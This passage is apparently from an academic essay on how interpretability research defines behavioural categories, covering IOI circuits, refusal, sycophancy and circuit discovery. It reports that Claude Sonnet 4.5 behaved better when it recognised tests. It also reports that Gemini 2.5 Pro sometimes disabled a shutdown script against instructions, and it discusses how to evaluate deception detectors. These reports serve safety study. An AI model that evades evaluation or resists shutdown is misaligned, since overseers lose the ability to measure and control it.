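Krickel and Goddu want to treat mental capacities in the same way. Researchers would start from existing categories, merge capacities that turn out to be homologous and split those that do not. To decide which capacities are homologous, Krickel and Goddu borrow the idea of a "character identity mechanism", a developmental mechanism that a trait needs in order to form and that no other mechanism can replace. In insects, one such mechanism involves the gene *Ultrabithorax*. When experimenters switch this gene off, a forewing grows where the hindwing should be.

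For mental capacities, the developmental mechanism includes learning. In a shorter account of the proposal, Krickel and Goddu ask whether human syntax and birdsong are one capacity. Infants and young songbirds both need to hear adults early in life, and both practise imperfectly before they master the skill. The neurons involved also share some features. Krickel and Goddu say that more research is needed to establish whether the underlying developmental mechanism is the same, and they present the proposal as a proof of concept.

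Krickel and Goddu write about animals, but one could extend the idea to language models by treating training as development. Two tasks would belong to the same category if the model could not learn either without the same step in training. Researchers could test this for IOI by removing passages with repeated names from the training text and seeing which other abilities fail to appear. But the requirement that nothing else can replace the mechanism may be too strict for networks, because training may produce an ability in more than one way, just as GPT-2 Small has Backup heads.

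### Behaviour and mechanism in interpretability

Williams and colleagues argue that the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research on neural networks is misleading. Behaviour still provides evidence after the search for a mechanism has begun, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. Studying edge cases and how a network fails can therefore narrow down the possible mechanisms before anyone examines its internals.

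Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true decomposition. Sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features in the same network depending on the experimenter's settings, and many researchers regard this as a flaw in the method. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention, and that different decompositions may suit different aims.

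Most of this concerns how behaviour can inform the study of mechanisms. Research on introspection in language models better illustrates revision in both directions. Early studies measured whether models' reports about themselves were accurate, but a model could give accurate reports by drawing on training text about language models in general. Later researchers therefore required a model to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs could. Another experiment planted a state directly in a model's activations and tested whether the model could report it. Critics then distinguished detecting that a state had been planted from identifying its content, and argued that the experiment had established only detection. Researchers had already narrowed the category of introspection, and this intervention on the model's internals gave them a reason to split it. Both of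 the resulting categories are still defined in terms of what the model can report.

### Circularity, and how to avoid it

Suppose that a circuit scores 0.9 on 700 prompts and 0.1 on another 300. Assume for simplicity that every prompt counts equally towards faithfulness. The mean is

(700 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.66

The circuit's score on all 1,000 prompts is below the 80 per cent that researchers usually require. The researchers studying it decide that the 300 prompts with low scores must belong to a different behaviour, and they redefine the original behaviour as the other 700. The circuit's score is now 90 per cent. The model and the circuit haven't changed, so the whole improvement comes from leaving out the 300 prompts.

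Selecting prompts by their scores would raise the average score even if the prompts did not really differ. If scores were random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would average about 0.5. Dropping the lowest 300 of 1,000 would raise the average to about 0.65, but a new set of prompts would average about 0.5 again.

Francken and colleagues' point about returning with a different task suggests a remedy, but the new task has to be one that the revised category could fail. Researchers who want to keep the 700 as a category should do the following:

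1. Describe the 700 prompts in terms of inputs and outputs only. They may notice, for instance, that the two names stand side by side in the 700 ("Mary and John") and have other words between them in the 300.
2. Write new prompts to fit that description, along with others that do not, and test the unchanged circuit on both. If the description is right, the scores should again be near 0.9 and 0.1.
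3. Predict an effect that played no part in the split, and check it.

If the researchers cannot complete the first step, the category is only "the prompts on which this circuit works". The circuit would then work on them by definition, which is the same problem as defining IOI by its 26 heads. The second step removes selection bias, since nobody chose the new prompts for their scores.

The third step is necessary because a circuit can score badly for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. Ablation might do more damage when the names are far apart. The same scores would then appear on new prompts even if the model handled both kinds of sentence the same way. So the researchers need to predict something about the intact model. If it uses different computations for the two kinds, a distraction that interferes with one may not affect the other. They might predict that mentioning the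 wrong name once more will cut accuracy by 20 percentage points when the names are side by side and hardly at all when they are apart. The undivided category gives no reason to expect this difference. If the prediction fails, they should keep the original category and report a faithfulness of 0.66.

### Errors in closing parentheses

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) used findings about a network's internals to predict how to correct its errors. They asked why language models often fail to close the right number of parentheses in computer code. A typical prompt ends in "print(str(str(819", which needs three closing parentheses. They split the task into four sub-tasks, for one to four closing parentheses, because each of their seven models has a single token for each of these sequences of parentheses. GPT-2 XL was right on every prompt that needed one or two parentheses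 and wrong on every prompt that needed three or four.

Rai and colleagues then measured what each attention head contributed directly to the logits of the four possible answers. Most of the accurate heads were accurate on only one sub-task. But in CodeLlama-7b, a model trained on code, one head favoured the right answer on nearly every prompt in all four sub-tasks, outperforming the full model, which averaged 96 per cent. Rai and colleagues concluded that models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones, and predicted that strengthening the reliable heads would correct the errors.

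To test this, Rai and colleagues ranked the heads using one set of prompts and multiplied the output of the highest-ranked ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. They measured accuracy on 150 other prompts per sub-task. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0 to about 100 per cent. With 60 heads boosted, every model reached about 100 per cent on every sub-task, except for GPT-2 Small on four parentheses, and they could not explain this exception.

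The prediction was less risky than it seems from these figures. If a head adds d to the right answer's lead over another answer, multiplying the head's output by α directly adds a further (α − 1)d. Rai and colleagues picked heads for which d was usually positive, so accuracy should rise if the boost is strong enough and later components do not counteract it. The experiment could still have failed, and some variants did. Boosting heads that ranked highly in a conventional circuit analysis worked in the larger models but not in most of the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting the ten effective heads gave an accuracy of about 100 per cent, but accuracy fell to about 4 per cent when the boost also included five heads from that analysis, which acted at earlier positions in the prompt.

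The study meets the standard only in part. The number of parentheses is a description in terms of inputs and outputs, but Rai and colleagues fixed the four sub-tasks before they examined the heads and did not revise them afterwards. The test prompts came from the same template as the earlier ones and differed only in their numbers. Rai and colleagues warn that synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness. They did predict a new effect, but it was an effect of altering the model, not a behaviour of the intact model on a new kind of prompt.

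Their findings could support treating closing parentheses as one behaviour, because a head handles all four numbers, or dividing it, because many heads handle only one. In GPT-2 XL, one of the more general heads attends to the parenthesis that still needs closing. A better test of such a revision than boosting the heads would be to predict how the intact model's errors change when the code contains square brackets or functions other than "str".

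### Where the IOI circuit fails

A circuit can do very badly on some prompts even when its average faithfulness score is good. To find such prompts for the IOI circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, made a million pairs from 1,000 IOI prompts and 1,000 comparison prompts. For each pair, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from the comparison prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, which is zero if the two assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case.

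The worst prompts were ordinary sentences from the task's template. In one, Erica and Justin go to the house and Justin gives a kiss to someone. The full model's top answer was "Erica", but the circuit's was "them" with most of the comparison prompts paired with this sentence in the worst cases. Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts. This would be a problem for Wang and colleagues' explanation, in which the object given plays no part.

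The evidence for a romantic category is weak, however. The dataset has only eight objects, and three of them (a ring, a kiss and a necklace) could count as romantic, so about four of the ten worst pairs should involve one by chance. Six do, but four of those six use the same sentence about Erica and Justin with different comparison prompts. The other four of the ten all involve a basketball. In an appendix, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso offer more evidence, but they still describe their explanation as speculation.

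The average divergence also depended heavily on the comparison prompts. It fell to 0.59 when they mentioned the same object and place as the original prompt, as they had in earlier work. The circuit still failed badly on some ordinary sentences, assigning high probability to a wrong name.

This study reaches only the first step of the standard. "Sentences about romantic gifts" describes inputs, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso arrived at it by looking at the worst cases, much as the researchers in the example noticed what distinguished their 300 prompts. The second step would be to write sentences about new objects, such as a bouquet or a love letter, and test the same circuit on them. The third would require a prediction about the full model. The full model gave the right name in all ten of the worst cases, so its answers provide no reason to split IOI, although the circuit's failures are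 a good reason to revise the circuit.

Wang and colleagues came closer to the standard than either of these studies when they repeated both names, because they tested how the intact model answered a new kind of prompt. But they did not then divide IOI, so they did not redraw a category either.

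## The view that human purposes set the categories

Wang and colleagues tested IOI with repeated names, and whether they should then have divided the category may depend on what they wanted it for. A linguist who uses GPT-2 Small to study English grammar has reason to keep the new sentences in the category, since they still contain indirect objects. But a programmer who wants to correct the model's mistakes has reason to treat them separately, because the model makes many of its mistakes on them. Pluralists about classification think both can be right, because they hold that no single scheme is correct for a whole field and that a category is good if it serves the purpose people made it for.

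A pluralist can accept that behaviours can be defined independently of the circuits that explain them. On this view, a discovery about circuits gives people a reason to redraw a category's boundaries only if the discovery affects their purpose.

### Several schemes within one science

Joseph McCaffrey and Jessey Wright defended pluralism about mental categories in *Neuroscience and Cognitive Ontology* (2022), but they think that not every classification is acceptable. In *Concepts*, a comment on Khalidi's work, McCaffrey cites the chapter for the point that brain activity sometimes varies because researchers wrongly assume that different tasks measure the same thing.

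Hochstein gives a fuller argument in *Categorizing the Mental* (2016). He argues partly against the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who proposed that psychology should drop the category "emotion" because it covers several unrelated mechanisms. Griffiths allowed that different sciences need different categories. "Pet", for example, is a poor category for physiology but might be a good one for a theory of domestication. Hochstein replies that purposes vary just as much within a science. Physicists treat water as a collection of molecules when they study diffusion, but as a continuous fluid when they predict its flow through a pipe. The continuous model is better for pipes even though physicists know that water consists of molecules.

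Griffiths, like Kim, used jade as an example of a bad category. Hochstein points to a 2005 paper in which two geologists, George Harlow and Sorena Sorensen, found a use for the category. Both kinds of jade, jadeite and nephrite, crystallise from watery fluids, typically occur with the same type of rock, and record what happens where tectonic plates converge. Geologists who study those processes therefore have reason to group the two together, although a chemist would separate them.

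The example supports pluralism less strongly than Hochstein suggests. "Jade" is useful to these geologists because the two minerals have similar origins, so a defender of mechanism-based categories could say that the geologists are still classifying by causes. But they could classify by more than one set of causes, and the minerals do not determine whether origin or composition matters more.

In *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, Gessell (2021) argues that the difficulty of knowing whether psychology's basic categories are correct pushes us towards instrumentalism, which treats them as tools. *How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes building categories around tasks, so that neuroscience can explain capacities in terms that fit everyday life. An instrumentalist still has to explain why some categories work so much better than others, and the obvious explanation is that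 the better ones match something in the world.

### Judging interpretability by its uses

A similar attitude has become influential in interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to the goal.

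They arrived at this partly because sparse autoencoders had disappointed them. For much of 2024 the team measured progress by how accurately these networks reconstructed activations with few features, but it was unclear what a given reconstruction error meant. They learned more by testing predictions. One was that a classifier built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

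Nanda and colleagues regard tiny models such as GPT-2 Small as so remote from current systems that findings may be quirks, and they want a convincing link to a goal before anyone studies them. They are writing about research methods, but the same standard can apply to behavioural categories, and indirect object identification (IOI), which was studied in GPT-2 Small, does badly by it.

One of their examples concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The purpose of the audit determined what counted as "misaligned behaviour", and the researchers used the model's internals to correct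 the measurement without changing that category.

In another case, behavioural evidence was enough to reclassify an episode. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. To find out whether this was misalignment or had a harmless explanation, Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two incompatible instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Someone who studies misaligned goals would therefore separate episodes caused by confusion from those caused by misalignment, although someone who runs the computer would count both as failures to shut down.

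A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that understanding a model and improving a score are separate achievements, and that researchers judged by scores will stop pursuing understanding. Scores could also come to determine the categories, if researchers kept whichever version of "deception" their detector scored best on. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this objection by allowing proxy tasks that test a prediction about how a model works, but research groups under pressure for results may not choose such tasks.

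### Refusal

People who build language models want them to decline dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Declining a request is different from judging it harmful, and a model can do one without the other. For example, it may refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a room, although the request is harmless.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this difference inside three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. The input to such a model ends with a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's request. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the request itself and again at the last formatting token. At each position they computed two centres, the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and the average for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored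 other requests by

s = cos(h, refused-harmful centre) − cos(h, answered-harmless centre)

where h is the activation for the new request and cos measures how closely two directions agree. A positive s means that the request lies closer to the refused, harmful ones.

The two groups used for the centres differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so comparing them cannot show which of these the activations reflect. The model's mistakes help distinguish the two. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered mostly lay near the harmful centre, and those for harmless requests that it refused lay near the harmless centre. At the last formatting token, the pattern reversed. The activations seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the first position and mainly refusal at the second, although in one model, Llama 2, the reversal appeared only in later layers.

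Zhao and colleagues also tested the difference by changing the model's activations. They took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model normally answers "No". When they pushed the activations along the "harmfulness direction", the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, the model tended to reply with something like "Certainly". When they pushed along the corresponding direction for refusal, it still answered "No". If the two directions carried the same information, they should have had the same effect.

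Later studies support the separation but complicate it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports an angle of about 81 degrees (a cosine of 0.16) between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering along the harm direction reversed 33 per cent of the model's judgements. The four models compared also differed in what refusal depends on. It was harmfulness in two, though the evidence for one of these is only correlational, and broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

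*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, and found a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. By contrast, *HARC* (2026) found the harmfulness and refusal directions tightly coupled in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and most separate in the late layers. The studies used different models and measured slightly different things, so the disagreement may be superficial. Still, researchers have found separate representations of harmfulness and refusal only in particular models and layers, and have not shown that language models in general have them.

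None of this requires anyone to split the category of refusal. Someone investigating complaints about unhelpful answers needs a category of all declined requests, whether or not the model represented them as harmful, while someone checking whether a model recognises danger needs a category of requests it represented as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across kinds of risk than refusal directions do. Someone who grouped episodes by these directions might therefore have one category of refusal and several of harm recognition, which would suit some purposes and not others.

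Purposes also help researchers decide what to change when a measure goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list of common ones, such as "Sorry, I cannot". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals by what they do in a conversation, found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals. By early 2026 the rate was between 0 and 4 per cent. A list that relied on apologies would therefore suggest that refusal had almost disappeared. Anyone who knows why refusals matter can see that the list should be changed and the category kept.

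In the same study, the style of responses varied with the kind of request, and responses about suicide and self-harm contained the most empathy and apology. A crisis service might have good reason to treat these as a separate behaviour, even if they turned out to share a mechanism with refusals to help copy a film.

### Sycophancy and its comparison prompts

Researchers use "sycophancy", the name of a human vice, both for models that agree with a user's mistakes and for models that flatter the user. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether these behaviours are separable inside a model. They distinguished sycophantic agreement with a false claim from genuine agreement with a true one and from praise. For each, they computed a direction in the model's activations as a difference between average activations. The three directions were distinct,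 and adding or subtracting one could strengthen or weaken the corresponding behaviour with little effect on the others. They found a similar structure across model families and sizes.

This is a strong reason to measure agreement and praise separately, especially for anyone who wants to reduce one of them, but a weaker reason to give up the general term. A company worried that its chatbot keeps customers by pleasing them may want to count both, since either could have that effect. A teacher who uses a model to mark essays has a different problem, because excessive praise would mislead students even if the model never accepted a false statement.

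The distinction between sycophantic and genuine agreement also shows that an output alone may not determine its category. "Yes, you're right" can be either kind of agreement. Classifying it requires knowing whether the claim was true and, preferably, what the model would have answered if the user had expressed no opinion. This evidence is still behavioural, but it comes from comparing episodes.

The choice of comparison can determine whether a search inside the network finds anything. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, look for pairs of sparse-autoencoder features in successive recorded layers that are active together and have similar directions. Each pair is a candidate connection in a circuit. Its score is

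S = P(pair active | target prompts) − P(pair active | comparison prompts)

where P is the share of prompts on which both features are active. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring pairs above a threshold, averages the directions of their features at each layer, and adds a multiple of this average to the residual stream to weaken the behaviour.

Their sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions in which the user first expresses a view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pair that responds to the multiple-choice format is active on 95 per cent of these prompts, and a pair that responds to the user's opinion is active on 60 per cent. If the comparison prompts are encyclopaedia articles, on which neither pair is active, the scores are 0.95 and 0.60, and the format pair looks like the better sign of sycophancy. If the comparison prompts are also multiple-choice questions, the format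 pair might score 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 and no longer look like a sign of sycophancy.

Saadatinia and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They kept the target prompts fixed, changed the comparison prompts, and measured how much steering reduced the behaviour. In another condition, they reshuffled which examples they used for both sets. They measured the reduction in sycophancy by the fall in the average probability of the answer that agrees with the user, and the reduction in toxicity by the fall in an automatic toxicity score.

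| Comparison prompts | Reduction in sycophancy | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0.070 | 0.167 |
| New sample from the same domain | 0.014 | 0.191 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| General web text | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| Both sets reshuffled (average of two) | 0.073 | 0.175 |

The search for sycophancy features failed completely when the comparison prompts were ordinary text. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that the score cannot isolate sycophancy when the comparison prompts lack the multiple-choice format. The search was, in effect, for whatever distinguishes survey questions from articles. The comparison prompts therefore help to define the behaviour, much as the prompts with three unrelated names did for IOI.

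The toxicity results were much more robust. With web text as the comparison, the selected connections overlapped by only 7 per cent with the original ones, but the steering directions were still fairly similar (an average cosine of 0.60) and the effect persisted. Toxic text probably differs from almost any harmless text in its vocabulary, so the choice of comparison text matters less.

The result for the new sample from the same domain is harder to explain. The sample should have matched the original format, yet the reduction fell to 0.014, below the 0.02 that Saadatinia and colleagues treat as noise. Matching the format may be necessary but not sufficient, or the method may be unstable for sycophancy. The experiment used one small model, and the original effect was only seven percentage points. It also concerned agreement with opinions on a survey, so even a successful search would have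 revealed little about praise.

### Deception and the problem of labels

Deception is probably the category that safety researchers most want and the hardest to turn into a dataset. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue that testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers do not yet have them. They consider several workarounds and judge them useful but insufficient on their own.

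The difficulty comes partly from the meaning of strategic deception, which involves trying to make someone believe something false to achieve an aim. If a model says that a shop closes at six when it closes at five, it may have made a mistake, followed an instruction to play a character, or tried to mislead the user, all with the same sentence. Researchers can tell a model to lie, which gives them clear labels, but those labels record what the researchers asked for. A detector trained on them may learn to recognise instructed lying and miss a model that misleads people without being told to.

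Refusal is much easier to label than deception, because a model's reply usually shows whether it declined. To label deception, researchers have to attribute beliefs and aims to the model. They can do this from behaviour, for instance by asking the same question in settings where a false answer would bring the model no advantage. The definition still doesn't mention attention heads or features, so it is independent of the circuits in the narrow sense. But if the behavioural tests disagree, researchers may want evidence from the network about what the model represents as true, and the evidence then looks much less independent than it does for refusal.

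Nanda and colleagues use deception as an example to warn about proxies in general. They imagine a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly admits in its reasoning that it should lie. The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on the strategic deception that people built it to catch. Its purpose therefore gives a reason to reject the dataset even if the detector scores perfectly on it.

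### Whether purpose-made categories extend to new cases

The lie detector also illustrates the main objection to pluralism. Safety researchers can test a model only in situations they have thought of, and they want to know what it will do in others. A category based on a human purpose may contain episodes that share nothing except that people object to them. In that case, researchers can infer little about the untested episodes from the ones they tested.

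Griffiths likewise required that findings about some emotions extend reliably to others. Hochstein replies that whether they extend far enough depends on which properties one cares about and how detailed the description is. Refusals illustrate his point. From a sample of refusals in 2024, one could correctly infer that users who were refused in 2026 would not get the help they had asked for, but not that the model would apologise.

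He also considers the worry that pluralism admits too many categories, since one could always contrive a situation in which a discredited category such as "phlogiston" is useful. He replies only that a category should not be eliminated just because it doesn't fit one ideal scheme, and he offers no test for when a category is good enough to keep. Safety researchers need such a test, and under pluralism it has to come from the purpose. If the purpose is to predict behaviour in new situations, a category that supports no such predictions fails by the pluralist's own standard. Nanda and colleagues accordingly advise researchers to try their proxies on different data, and to change a proxy that no longer tracks the goal.

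This reply is correct but incomplete, because a test on new data can reveal a bad category only after someone has thought of the data to test. For rare and dangerous behaviour, that may be too late. Evidence about whether behaviours share a mechanism could give some earlier warning. If instructed lies and spontaneous deception depended on different parts of the network, researchers would have reason to distrust a detector trained on only one of them, even before it missed a case.

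A pluralist can accept this and use circuits as evidence whenever the purpose is prediction. That leaves a fairly narrow disagreement with the mechanism-first view. Suppose researchers found two mechanisms for deception and built a detector for each. Someone who holds the mechanism-first view would say the researchers had discovered two behaviours. A pluralist would accept the division for the engineers who maintain the detectors, but a regulator who wanted to know how often a model deceived its users would still have good reason to count both kinds of case together.

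## Do examples of one behaviour share one mechanism?

The two mechanisms for deception were hypothetical, but researchers have looked for more than one mechanism behind much simpler behaviours. They usually find one circuit using some examples of a behaviour, find another using different examples, and compare the two. The number of mechanisms they report depends a good deal on what they count as a difference between circuits.

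### One circuit for two tasks

In their 2026 work on data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues first checked whether the standard method would reveal two mechanisms in one dataset. They mixed prompts from different tasks to be fairly sure that there were two. One task was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which the model has to track which thing is in which container. A prompt might say that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, then begin a sentence about what box D contains.

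Each circuit consists of the 5 per cent of edges in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, that EAP-IG scored highest. The table gives the normalised faithfulness of three such circuits on new prompts.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

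A transfer test checks whether a circuit found on one set of prompts stays faithful on another. The first two circuits both fail badly when tested on each other's task, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, so its scores give no reason to suspect that the dataset contains two tasks.

In the mixed circuit, 28 per cent of the edges also appear in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two, with no sign of a third mechanism that handles both tasks.

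The result does not depend on a balanced mixture. In GPT-2 Small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with sequence completion, in which the model continues a list of names that appeared earlier. When IOI made up only 30 per cent of the prompts, the mixed circuit scored 88 per cent as high on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. Patching each edge directly gave a similar result for an even mixture of the same two tasks. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the cruder method, showed the same effect in seven of nine pairs of tasks. One exception was addition with entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

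Averaging over prompts can hide the fact that they use two different mechanisms, though it doesn't always. A good average score, such as the 87 per cent for the original IOI circuit, is therefore not evidence that the prompts share a mechanism.

### Variants of one task

Next, Rai and colleagues looked for differences within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or kind of word. For IOI they added a third person, inserted an extra sentence, reversed the order of the names, used the passive, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For entity binding they changed the number of boxes and asked about the first, second or any later item in a list of eight.

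They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. The shortfall of the circuit from variant i on the prompts of variant j is

shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here f is faithfulness, C_i and C_j are the two circuits, and D_j is the test set of variant j. Faithfulness varies somewhat with the choice of test prompts, so each test set was repeatedly resampled to measure how far apart two estimates for the same circuit could be. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall exceeded this noise, typically about 0.06.

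| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Three of the four IOI failures in both directions involve the same change, from names to letters, in three different models.

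The criterion also treats small and large failures alike. On the addition task, no circuit fell more than about 0.03 short on a related variant, yet two pairs count as transferring only one way because the noise was even smaller. One of the seven failures in both directions may be an artefact of the formula. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the eighth item in a list scored 0.96 on questions about the third item, whose own circuit scored 1.08. The formula counts this as a shortfall of 0.12, even though the eighth-item circuit's score was closer to 1, and so to the full model's behaviour.

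The change from names to letters is better evidence. In GPT-2 Small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, where the letters circuit scored 0.83. On names, the letters circuit scored 0.60 and the names circuit 0.73. Direct patching of every edge also showed failures in both directions, with larger gaps. But the names circuit that scored 0.56 came from sentences with both orders of names. When EAP-IG used only sentences in which the giver's name comes first, it found a circuit that scored 0.77 on letters, close to the letters circuit's score. So how badly a names circuit fails on letters depends on which names prompts were used to find it.

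The noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. Rai and colleagues report that even circuits from two halves of the same variant's data overlap by only 0.58 (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either). Between variants, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. By this measure, most pairs of variants differ only slightly more than two samples of one variant do.

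### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

Comparing variants works only if somebody has already thought of the right variants. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts by how the model processes them, and only then looking for circuits. Their method runs as follows:

1. Calculate an attribution score for every edge on each prompt separately, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total absolute score, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
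3. Use principal component analysis to compress this record to 20 numbers. It has over 30,000 entries for GPT-2 Small and about a million for Llama-3.1-8B.
4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts points near one another in the same group.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

The method easily separated whole tasks. It sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence completion examples in GPT-2 Small into seven groups, each containing only one of the tasks. The circuits from these groups mostly worked on one task and failed on the other, while circuits from seven random groups of the same sizes worked on both.

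The method was much less successful within tasks. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, it put most prompts from the two variants in different groups. But only four of these pairs then showed a clear boundary, with different circuits covering different variants, and random groups also showed a boundary for two. On the remaining pairs, the method did not consistently beat random grouping.

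The method also had to be given the number of variants, K. When a statistical rule chose K for tasks with two or three variants, the median choice was ten. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, and say that results with the right K show only what the method could find when given that number.

Addition in Llama-3.1-8B shows why the groups need further testing. The method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three. But the circuits found directly for each kind of sum both scored 0.93 on sums of two and 0.90 on sums of three. Circuits found from the groups behaved differently, and the one for sums of two covered only those sums. Researchers could therefore conclude that there are two mechanisms or one, depending on which prompts they used to find the circuits.

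Rai and colleagues want the examples that share a computation to determine a circuit's scope, which is the mechanism-first view in practice. They acknowledge that researchers must still work out what each group of such examples has in common, and that it is unclear how to assign new prompts to groups. Until they solve those problems, researchers can infer little from a group about prompts outside the dataset.

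### Templates and prompt families

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in several templates, identified a circuit for each prompt separately, and compared the circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and hardly any between the groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M, and for IOI and a task about which of two numbers is greater.

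Chance variation between prompts would not produce such a clear division. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways and any new template might activate another circuit. They consider this a defect both in current models and in the way researchers define tasks. But thousands of templates might still use only a few circuits. In their example, one of the two groups contained several templates.

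In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Gabriel Franco and colleagues took a more optimistic view of similar findings. They traced the signals between attention heads on individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small and two other models. They found that the resulting circuits fell into "prompt families", and suggested studying a representative circuit for each family. They also found that the same Name Mover head could receive different signals under different templates while still copying the right name. If so, two prompts can use the same heads in different ways, and comparing lists of heads would not reveal the difference.

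### Several mechanisms on one prompt

In the cases discussed so far, a model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. A model can also combine several mechanisms on a single prompt, which has quite different consequences for how to divide a behaviour.

Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger found in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) that models use three mechanisms for entity binding. Earlier work had suggested that models retrieve an item by its position in the list. They found that this positional mechanism works poorly in the middle of long lists, where models also rely on a lexical mechanism, which uses the word bound to the item, and a reflexive one, which points directly at the item. The balance between the three changes with the item's position.

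This fits the results for lists of eight. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first item scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth item's own circuit scored 0.93. The grouping method isolated questions about the first and last items but mixed those about the middle ones. Edge overlap in Qwen2.5-7B fell steadily with distance. It was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. Because the change is gradual, splitting the category between any two neighbouring positions would separate questions that the model answers in nearly the same way.

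Addition is an even clearer case. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), found that language models add numbers using a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general procedure. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the logits of the answers that fit. The combined effect of several neurons favours the right answer.

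Splitting addition into separate behaviours by mechanism would therefore be impractical. Ten heuristics that can each apply or not give up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each combination could count as a separate behaviour. The circuits that transferred well between kinds of addition contained whole MLP blocks, so they could include many heuristics. Their transfer shows that the same blocks matter for different sums, but not that the model uses a single method.

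### Different circuits with the same effect

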